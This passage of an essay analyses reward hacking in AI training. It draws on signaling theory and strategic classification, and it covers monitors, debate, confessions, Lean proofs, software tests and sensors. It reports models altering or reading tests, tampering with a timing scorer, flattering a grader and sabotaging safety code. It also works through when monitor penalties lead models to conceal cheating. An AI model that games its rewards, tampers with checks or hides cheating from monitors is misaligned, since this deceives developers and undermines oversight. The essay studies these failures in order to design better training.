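All of these penalties still apply equally to honest and faked improvement, because they penalize change whether or not the model is faking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a direct test in which a language model was trained to please an AI judge, with no KL penalty and with four strengths of penalty from 0.001 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking every time. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge", since it limits the damage a flawed proxy can do without repairing the proxy, and notes that some recent large-scale training runs have dropped it.

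Training can also impose a cost on some hacks without anyone designing it. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each. When every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, the share of hacks among rewarded answers fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, although the runs varied widely and the median was 11%. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a wrong answer that is rewarded on one problem but fails on the other 63 loses more than it gains. Copies of the model with separate parameters for each problem did not show this difference.

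This resembles the fiddler crab with a weak claw, who loses ordinary fights even though no one singles him out as a cheat. It also suggests which errors in a checker to repair first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors and found that true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. The errors that matter most reward a mistake the model already makes on many problems. However, the protection failed at high learning rates, where even the hack that was rewarded on only one problem spread.

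### Steering effort toward improvement

Machine learning researchers have modeled the cost of gaming since about 2015 under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes a game between a party that designs a rule for classifying people, such as a credit score, and a person who can change the rule's inputs at some cost. It aims to find rules that stay accurate when people game them. But some people respond to a test by studying, and they would have no reason to study if effort could not change the result.

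Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can make someone improve rather than game the measure. Their example is a student with a fixed amount of effort and a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework score.

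An hour of cheating raises either the test score or the other score by 3, while an hour of studying raises both by 2. If the grade depends only on the test, the student gains more by cheating and so cheats. If the two scores count equally, studying raises the grade by 2 and either kind of cheating raises it by only 1.5. Studying is the best choice whenever the test's weight is between one-third and two-thirds. The teacher can therefore make studying the better choice by setting the weights, without making cheating any harder.

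This stops working if cheating is too productive. Suppose an hour of cheating or copying adds 5 points. The student can then replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each and get the same two scores with 12 minutes left over. No grading rule that rewards higher scores can make that student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle, and that some simple weighted sum of the scores will produce the effort the teacher wants if any such grading rule can.

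A developer could use the same idea by combining graders so that honest work satisfies all of them but each hack satisfies only one. That would fail against a hack that raises every score, like that of the model that told its grader its answer met the rubric criteria. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) is more pessimistic. It applies an economic model of employees with several tasks to AI, and argues that reward hacking is inevitable whenever the evaluation measures fewer dimensions than the true objective has. But the student also has more ways to spend effort than the teacher has scores, and the teacher can still get what she wants in the first case. Whether a limited evaluation invites hacking depends on what the available hacks yield compared with honest work, which can't be determined by counting dimensions.

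To find out whether faking a reward can be made costly, the designer needs to know which actions cause which results. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) define gaming as a response that changes the score but not the quality behind it, and improvement as one that changes both. For example, a software company might favor applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the policy will improve applicants. If good engineers merely happen to contribute more, the policy will lead applicants to contribute more without making them better at the job. The same records of past applicants can fit both explanations. Miller and colleagues proved that anyone who can reliably design rules that produce improvement could also use them to discover cause and effect, so designing such rules is at least as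 hard as discovering cause and effect.

They also show that a proxy with no causal effect on quality can still encourage improvement if the costs are right. In their example, a person can work on the cause of quality, on a visible result of quality, or on both, and the rule rewards only the visible result. If working on both costs less than working on the result alone, the person improves. If working on both costs more, quality falls. The designer therefore has to know the costs as well as the causes, but a developer training a model has the advantage of choosing some of the costs.

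*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) considers people who face a series of tests, moving up a level when they pass and down when they fail. Gaming any single test takes less effort than improving, but a skill carries over to later tests, while a trick has to be repeated each time. Long-term rewards can therefore make honesty worthwhile where a single test could not. This probably would not work for an AI in training, because training stores a successful hack in the same parameters as a skill, so the model can repeat the hack with no extra effort.

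### Penalizing the cheating that a monitor catches

Developers can also try to penalize faking itself. A monitor, often another AI model, checks the work for signs of cheating, and the training procedure withholds the reward if the monitor finds any. In *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Hochberg models which behavior such a penalty favors. The analysis treats training as a form of selection in which the behavior with the highest payoff eventually prevails.

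The model can work honestly, cheat overtly, cheat and conceal it, or report that it can't solve the task. Some tasks are impossible, and w is the probability the model assigns to a task being impossible. Completing a task earns 1. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work costs 0.3, cheating costs 0.05, concealing it costs another 0.05, and the monitor detects 90% of overt cheating and 30% of concealed cheating.

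| Behavior | No penalty | Reward withheld if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Overt cheating | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.60 |

Without a penalty, overt cheating pays best. The penalty makes it nearly worthless, and on a task that the model is sure it can solve, honest work now pays best, with 0.70 against 0.60. So the penalty does what its designers hoped there. On a task that may be impossible, honest work earns only 0.7 × (1 − w) on average, while cheating earns the same as before. Concealed cheating pays more than honest work when

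0.6 > 0.7 × (1 − w), or w > 0.14

In Hochberg's own example, the penalty restores honest work below a threshold of 0.08. Above that, it replaces overt cheating with concealed cheating. The developer sees fewer detections in both cases. The last column of the next table shows how much concealed cheating the monitor would have to detect to make honest work the better option for the AI.

| Chance that the task is impossible | Honest work | Concealed cheating | Detection rate needed |
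|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 27% |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 34% |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 90% |

A monitor that is good enough for ordinary tasks may thus be far too weak for impossible ones, where honest work earns no reward. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart treats them alike, so training would favor concealed cheating on all tasks if more than 14% of them were impossible. That share is plausible. Hochberg notes that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in one cybersecurity benchmark, though some of those may only have been very hard.

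In signaling theory terms, the penalty is a cost of cheating that applies only when the cheating is caught. Concealed cheating beats overt cheating whenever the difference in their detection probabilities, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, exceeds the cost of concealment, here 0.05. Hochberg assumes that the training objective includes this cost. Often it won't, unless concealed cheating happens to be less successful, and without the cost, any reduction in detection favors concealment.

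A large enough fine can make concealed cheating unprofitable even on impossible tasks. If the training procedure also deducts a fine of φ from any flagged attempt, concealed cheating earns 0.6 − 0.3φ, so the fine must exceed twice the reward. In Hochberg's example, it would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward. But monitors also flag honest work by mistake. If they do so 10% of the time, the fine has to exceed three times the reward instead of two, and some honest work is fined too. If the monitor flags honest work as often as concealed cheating, no fine helps, which is the problem of a uniform cost again. A fine also widens the advantage of concealed over overt cheating. And the developer can't calculate the right fine from the monitor's reports, because they don't show how much cheating it misses.

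Hochberg considers two alternatives. In the first, the developer repairs the flaw that cheating exploits, so that cheating brings no reward whether or not the monitor detects it. In the second, the developer keeps the penalty but gives the model a reward r for reporting that a task is impossible. The developer checks some of these reports and gives no reward for those it finds false. r must exceed 0.6 to compete with concealed cheating. When r = 0.8, the share of reports checked determines which behavior brings the most reward.

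| Reports checked | Honest work pays best | Concealed cheating pays best | Reporting pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | w below 0.07 | Never | w above 0.07 |
| 29% | w below 0.14 | Never | w above 0.14 |
| 50% | w between 0 and 0.14 | w between 0.14 and 0.50 | w above 0.50 |

If the developer checks too rarely, the model gives up on tasks it could probably have solved, but if checks are too frequent, honestly reporting an uncertain task becomes too risky and the model goes back to concealed cheating. The right rate again depends on how much the model gains from concealed cheating, which the developer can't see. Even at a 29% check rate, the model reports any task with at least a 15% chance of being impossible, so it abandons many it could have solved.

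Unlike a penalty, this scheme gives the model a better option than cheating when a task is impossible. But when the scheme is introduced may matter. Hochberg also simulated a network that uses the same parameters for all tasks. Reports had failed to replace concealed cheating by the end of about half the runs with a simple training method, and all runs with a more common one. False reports on solvable tasks earn less than honest work, and learning from those tasks made the network less likely to report on any task. Rewarding reports from the start prevented this failure in nearly all runs.

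Nobody has measured these costs and detection rates in a real language model. Hochberg lists nine published experiments that broadly fit the theory. In one, models trained against a lie detector deceived in more than 85% of their responses when the detector was less accurate, and answered honestly when it was more accurate or when a stronger penalty held them close to the original model. Another set of experiments, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, trained models on coding tasks where they could pass a visible test without solving the problem, and penalized them when a deception detector flagged them. Hochberg reanalyzed the results by counting the runs in which the pass rate on the visible test exceeded the pass rate on all tests by more than 30 percentage points.

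| Weight of the penalty | Runs with a large gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| 1 | 46 of 86 (53%) |
| 3 | 31 of 90 (34%) |
| 10 | 13 of 90 (14%) |

Heavier penalties went with less cheating here, so penalties do not always lead models to hide their cheating. But of the 67 runs that the detector scored as clean by two different measures, 33 still had a gap of more than 10 points between the two kinds of test, and all 33 had a weak KL penalty or none. This suggests that a uniform penalty can help a targeted one, perhaps by keeping the model close to behavior on which the detector is accurate. A small gap does not prove that a model worked honestly, because a model that fails both kinds of test can also have one.

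### Asking for help, debating and confessing

Some designs try to make a model lose less by being honest than by cheating, without relying on detecting the cheating. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested one in 2018, based on Spence's signaling game. They imagined an AI that plans using its own estimate of what people want. If it asks a human what to do, the human may replace its choice. The AI loses little from this if its estimate is close to the human's, but a lot if its estimate is far off. Willingness to ask could therefore signal that the AI's goals match the human's.

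Suppose that asking the human about a decision costs a well-aligned system 0.1 on average and a badly aligned one 0.6. If the designers offer a benefit worth 0.3 for asking, such as more freedom to act elsewhere, only the well-aligned system asks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves recognized a weakness in this scheme. A badly aligned system could ask only about the nine decisions in ten where it agrees with the human, which costs it nothing, and so look exceptionally willing to ask. They concluded that a workable design would have to consider what the system asks about as well as how often, but they did not build one.

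The proposal also assumes a system that already has goals and acts strategically on them, because only such a system loses anything when a human overrules it. A model in training loses nothing by being overruled unless that lowers its score. According to Hochberg, OpenAI's expanded graders now reward models for asking for clarification. That may well reduce cheating, as rewarding honest reports does in his model, but it gives every model the same reason to ask, so asking reveals little about whether a model's goals match ours.

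Debate uses a second AI to make lying costly. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two models argue for different answers before a human judge, with a reward for the winner. Their central claim is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, because the liar has to keep a whole story consistent while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If so, the judge doesn't have to know the answer, and the opponent imposes the cost of lying, much as rivals do on a sparrow with an exaggerated bib.

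The more often a judge picks the true side of a debate, the less reward a debater can expect from lying. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, language models debated questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. For judges that were weaker language models, the figures were 76% and 48%. If a win earns a reward of 1, a debater facing the human judges would earn 0.88 on average by arguing for the true answer and 0.12 by arguing for the false one. Judges also became more accurate when the experimenters selected debaters for persuasiveness, as one would expect if true answers are easier to argue for.

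That is good evidence for the claim, but it comes from a favorable setting. The debaters could quote the story, and a mechanical check showed the judges which quotations were genuine, so part of the honest side's advantage came from evidence that nobody could fake. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges. Debate consistently beat having a single model argue for an answer that might be false. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics and coding.

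Beth Barnes and Christiano described a more basic problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that the honest opponent can't find the error, despite knowing there is one. The opponent then can't convincingly distinguish the argument from a long, sound one. Debate therefore penalizes lying only on questions where someone can locate the flaw.

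OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) tries instead to let a model be honest without losing reward. After giving its answer, the model writes a separate report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore admit it and keep the reward. Under Hochberg's first kind of penalty, by contrast, the model would lose the reward as soon as the monitor learned of the cheating.

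Suppose the judge accepts 95% of honest confessions and 70% of false denials. The average reward is then 0.25 higher for confessing than for denying, even though the judge misses most lies. For confessing to earn more, the judge only has to accept true confessions more often than false denials. This is a much weaker requirement than the 90% detection rate that a penalty needed on impossible tasks. A judge could still fail to meet it by accepting smooth denials more often than confused admissions.

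OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5, using situations designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not of violations, so it depends partly on how often the model broke its instructions. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, and much of their honesty was present before training. The results therefore show that models often admit what they have done when there is no penalty for admitting it, but they provide less evidence about whether the separate reward would keep confessions honest under heavy training.

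A model also can't confess to a fault it doesn't recognize, and confessing leaves the reward for cheating in place. A developer who learns of cheating from a confession will be tempted to punish it. If admitting to a hack lost the model a reward of 1 in even 30% of cases, the expected loss of 0.3 would exceed the 0.25 gained by confessing, and the model would again earn more by denying the hack. Developers can use confessions to find flaws in their tests or to warn users without creating this problem, as long as what they learn does not lower the score of the original answer.

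## Can an AI's reward be made physically hard to fake?

### What an index would be in training

Penalties deter cheating only if a monitor detects enough of it, and confessions leave the reward for cheating in place. Developers would need neither penalties nor confessions if the reward were an index, a signal that is physically hard to fake, like the height of a tiger's scratch marks. In training, this would be a score that the model can raise only by achieving the goal. A checker that accepts even one kind of bad work therefore isn't an index. A checker that sometimes rejects good work can still be one, because its mistakes slow training down without giving the model a way to fake success.

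An index used in training needs a constraint that holds against everything the model might ever try, so making faking difficult isn't enough. In Spence's game, a certificate that cheaters could obtain 5% of the time remained informative because their chance of success stayed at 5%. Training raises the chance of a successful hack, because each hack that earns the reward makes the next more likely.

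Few AI rewards have a physical constraint of that kind, and the nearest equivalent is a logical constraint. The table ranks four common kinds of reward by how close they come to being an index.

| Reward | What a high score guarantees | What it leaves open | Main ways to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the intended statement | Prove an easier statement, or exploit a bug in the checker |
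| Software tests | Correct output on the tested inputs, if nobody interfered with the tests | All other inputs | Store the expected answers, or alter the tests |
| Physical sensor | Something produced this reading | What produced it | Change what the sensor detects, or its signal |
| Judgment by a person or model | The judge approved | Whether the work is good | Persuade or mislead the judge |

### Machine-checked proofs

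*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. Lean rejects a proof if any step is invalid, however eminent or persuasive its author.

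Formal proofs have become much faster to produce without becoming less reliable, as an index should. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November they could do it in 30 hours. When AI made good cover letters easy to write, weak applicants could send them too, but a false statement has no valid proof, however easy proofs become to write.

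The largest release of AI mathematics so far was only partly formal. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Around 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

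The withdrawals are weak evidence for Lean, though, because all three go back to one error, and an error placed at random would have had a 55% chance of falling in a manuscript without code. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean examines every step, including those that human readers skim. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

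### Proving a statement and stating the right one

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right but applies to "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false.

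That mistake would not help a model cheat, because nobody can prove a false statement. A model could, however, exploit a mistake that made the statement trivially true. Suppose the code accidentally covered only values of a greater than 0 and less than 1. No whole number lies in that range, so the statement would be true simply because there are no cases to check. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, and a model in training would receive the reward for proving one of the most famous theorems in mathematics.

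Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, around 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, so this was not cheating, and Buzzard has no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail. But a training procedure that rewarded any paper with working Lean code would have given the same reward for the corollary as for the conjecture.

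Checking that a statement means what was intended can take a lot of work. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That makes sense for this theorem because it lists every finite simple group, so a wrongly defined group would probably leave the real one off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But the existence of a proof would not reveal a definition that made a theorem too easy.

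Developers can close most of this gap by fixing the statement before training and letting the model supply only the proof. The remaining ways to cheat involve the software. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a flaw that can let an invalid proof through, and a proof can also assume its conclusion as an extra axiom. Developers can list the axioms a proof uses and run it through a second checker written independently. They also have to run the check themselves, where the model can't tamper with it. Buzzard declined to vouch for Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem until he had seen them compile, which took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

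### Software tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, but a program can pass a hundred tests by storing only those hundred answers. Checks on the final answer to a mathematics problem have a similar weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that these checks don't examine how the model reached the answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns as much reward as a sound derivation.

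Secret, randomly chosen inputs make stored answers useless, but passing tests on them doesn't prove that a program is correct. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests and a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000. If it is wrong on only one input in a billion, it will almost certainly pass both. That error rate may be acceptable for a spreadsheet, but a security flaw can consist of a single input that an attacker knows.

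Coding models also often work in the same environment as the tests, so they can read or change the tests. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured how often models exploit this access. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing one expected output. A program could then pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate was the cheating rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one set based on real software repairs.

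A programmer who finds such a contradiction might reasonably decide that the test is right and the instructions are out of date. But on a set of shorter problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from about 90% to 1%. In another version of the software repairs, giving the model a way to stop and report the contradiction reduced the rate from 54% to 9%, as we would expect from Hochberg's model of rewarded reports. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero.

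In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported how often OpenAI's o3 cheated on tasks that were possible to complete. The model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the research tasks partly because it could see their scoring code. On one task, which asked for a faster version of a training program, it cheated in all 21 attempts. In some cases, it tampered with how the scorer measured time, so that a slow program appeared fast. These figures include only the cheating that METR found.

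*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) examines what happens when training rewards such behavior. Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing several hacks, then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's own training that they knew could be hacked. One hack ended the test program early with the exit code that signals success. The model learned to use the hacks and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable reduced this wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time.

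The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and described the hacks in advance, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training produces hacking. None of the three studies reports how often today's models hack in normal use. They show that passing the tests stops being informative when the model can reach them, and that the remedy is often to move the tests out of its reach rather than to penalize the model.

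### Physical sensors

Sensors can tie an AI's reward to changes in the physical world, but a reading guarantees only that something produced it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) lists two older examples. A robot meant to grasp an object learned to position itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the model that scored it. In another experiment, artificial evolution was supposed to design a circuit that generated a regular signal, but the resulting circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead. The researchers could hardly have prevented this, because it depended on equipment outside the experiment.

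No model can avoid the constraints of physics, but it may be able to fake the measurement that its reward depends on. Warming a ton of water by 10°C takes about 42 megajoules of heat by any method. If the reward depends on a thermometer in the tank, however, the model can warm only the thermometer, which takes almost no heat. The reading is linked to the thermometer's temperature and that temperature to the water's, much as a stag's roar is linked to his vocal tract and the tract to his size. The model can exploit the weaker link, which is between the thermometer and the water. A cryptographic signature on a camera's images has the same limit. It can show that nobody altered an image after the camera took it, but the image may still be of a photograph held in front of the lens.

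Researchers call this problem measurement tampering. Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets for it in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each case had several measurements, which could all be positive either because the desired outcome had occurred or because something had interfered with them. A detector had to tell the two apart after learning from easier cases where the measurements were trustworthy. The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the highest possible performance. The datasets used text and simulations, and the models are now old, so the work is more useful for defining the problem than for estimating how well detectors could do today.

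Additional sensors help if the model has to fool each one separately. If an attempt to fool one sensor succeeds half the time, an attempt to fool ten independent sensors succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. But if all ten send their data through one cable, the model needs to succeed only once, by replacing the data on that cable. Even with independent sensors, a training run of a million attempts would give the model many chances to find a combination that works.

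### Judgments by people and models

A high score from a judge guarantees only that the judge approved. In one case, a model got full marks for telling its grader that its answer met the rubric criteria. Better judges reduce such errors, but some kinds of work have no good judges yet.

Research proposals are an example. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs, and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

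With 92 pairs, a judge guessing at random would reach 60% about one time in thirty, and the best of several such judges would do so more often. So even the original result shows only slight ability. A developer who trained a model to write proposals that such a judge prefers would be rewarding the judge's quirks almost as much as quality. If people disagree with the experts' labels on about a quarter of the pairs, a model could also gain by appealing to its graders' judgments.

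The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what that reasoning shows. These findings weaken some researchers' hope that a model's visible reasoning would be an index of how it reached its answer.

### A proxy that never misranks anything

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy is safe to optimize no matter how training proceeds. They compare policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if some policy has a higher average score than another under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

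Suppose developers value a fast program at 10, a slow one at 2 and a broken one at 0. Their tests give 1 to any program that works and 0 to a broken one. The tests never rank a worse program above a better one, but they do misrank these two policies:

| Policy | True value | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Always write a slow program | 2 | 1 |
| Write a fast program 90% of the time and a broken one 10% of the time | 9 | 0.9 |

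Dividing the true values by 10 makes both scales run from 0 to 1. The slow program is then worth 0.2 on the true scale and 1 on the test scale. A policy that writes a fast program with probability λ, and otherwise a broken one, averages λ on both scales. For any λ between 0.2 and 1, this policy is truly better than the slow program but scores lower on the test. The conflict disappears only if the slow program has the same value on both scales. The same argument applies to every other outcome, so ruling out all such conflicts requires every outcome to have the same value on both scales, and the two rewards then rank all policies identically.

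The theorem extends this to models that make a series of decisions. Over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if the proxy or the true reward is constant, or if the two rank every policy in the same order. The paper's abstract leaves out the case of identical rankings, which would include a perfect proxy. The result still holds if we exclude bad policies and consider only those that come close to the highest score, or if we consider only those that are almost deterministic.

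Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. For example, if a model always writes the same kind of program, its only policies are "broken", "slow" and "fast", and the tests never rank them in the wrong order. The developer still has to find such a proxy. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone, worth 1, then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. Language models choose their words at random and training adjusts the probabilities, so their set of policies is not finite and the proof does not cover them.

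The theorem is a weak predictor of hacking because a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one policy to the other. In the example, the outcome depends on why the fast programs sometimes fail. If the model can fix the failures and keep the speed, its test score improves and the true value rises from 9 to 10. If fast programs inevitably fail more often, training favors slow ones, and the true value falls from 9 to 2 while the score rises by 0.1. The theorem does not distinguish between these cases. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

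"Hackable" also covers more than faking. The tests may be a good index of whether a program works if nobody can interfere with them or store the answers. A model that switches to slow programs has not faked anything, but it has neglected speed, which the tests don't measure. An index can therefore be safe against faking and still give a model reason to neglect other things its developers care about. The theorem allows for an index of the whole goal, such as a Lean check when the developers want only a proof of one fixed statement. If they also want a proof that people can understand, the check is hackable.

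### Evaluation that covers only part of quality

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, March 2026) derives this neglect as a general result. It assumes that work has more dimensions of quality than the evaluation measures, that effort is limited, and that the evaluation influences how the model divides its effort. The strength of this influence is λ, which lies between 0 and 1. The model gives a measured dimension with true weight w and reward weight r a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, but gives an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w.

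Suppose two dimensions, correctness and clarity, are equally valuable, and the quality of each equals the square root of the hours spent on it. The model has 100 hours, and the evaluation measures only correctness, with r = w = 1.

| Influence of the evaluation (λ) | Hours on correctness | Hours on clarity | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

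Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than they would in the best allocation, and usually get less, so total quality falls short of its maximum. They call this reward hacking, but in the example, the hours spent on correctness produce real correctness. The shortfall is also measured against an ideal allocation, so a model with a total quality of 13.4 might still be much better than it was before training.

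The argument depends heavily on the assumption that each hour improves only one dimension. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, an hour of studying raised two scores at once. Wang and Huang accept that such overlaps reduce neglect of the unmeasured dimensions, but argue that some remains unless the measured dimensions capture them completely. That is a reasonable reply, but it means that the problem is no longer inevitable and that its size is unknown.

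Their second result concerns models that use tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that must work together. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. With five checks per tool, the developers would cover 91% of the dimensions for 10 tools and 10% for 100. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, coverage approaches zero as tools are added.

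How much an evaluation covers depends on whether bad work of any kind can still get a good score, rather than on the number of scores. Wang and Huang reject the objection that a single check of the final result covers many interactions at once. They argue that a single score gives the model only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. By that count, a proof checker that outputs only "accepted" or "rejected" would cover one dimension, although one invalid step anywhere in 13 million lines changes its output. Wang and Huang also name formal verification as a case where evaluation could cover every dimension and their framework would not apply.

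Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability, models will gain more from producing work that evaluators find hard to assess than from doing better work. They haven't proved this, and the cheating that METR found was cruder. But proof checkers are less vulnerable to this tactic than other judges, because a longer or more intricate proof takes more computing power to check but is no more likely to get an invalid step accepted.

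### How much training can rely on checkable goals

Developers might accept these limits and train mainly on tasks with good checks. A proof checker can score millions of attempts without a human judge, and the results of October and November 2026 show how far AI has come in a field where such checks exist. The supply of checkable tasks is also growing. Hales describes a project launched in September that aims to translate "all known math into formal code". The same methods can prove that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. Skills such as planning, finding errors and abandoning a failed approach may carry over from checkable tasks to those that nobody can check.

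This argument is strong for mathematics and much of programming, but weaker for goals such as giving good advice, choosing a research direction or writing a fair summary, because someone would first have to define the goal exactly. The classification of finite simple groups needed thousands of lines of definitions even though mathematicians already agreed on what every term meant, and there is no comparable agreement about good advice. A specification of such a goal would be another proxy, and a perfect check would only enforce that proxy more strictly.

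It is also uncertain how much progress in checkable fields carries over to other work. The newer models' scores on *TASTE* suggest that it does not automatically improve judgment about research, though one small test can't settle this. Harmful habits can carry over too. In Anthropic's experiment, a model that learned to cheat on coding tests went on to sabotage other work. Weak checks in a supposedly checkable field could therefore cause harm well outside it.

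Many tasks can be checked mechanically only in part, so it matters how developers combine the mechanical score with the judge's. Suppose a proof earns 1 point if Lean accepts it and up to 1 point from a judge for clarity. If the training procedure adds the two scores, a clear but invalid argument can earn 1, as much as a valid proof that nobody can follow. If it multiplies them, the invalid argument earns nothing, and persuading the judge raises the reward only when the proof is valid. The model can still fake clarity, but not correctness. For a research proposal or advice, however, a mechanical check could cover only details such as whether the quotations are accurate, and the judge would have to decide almost everything else.
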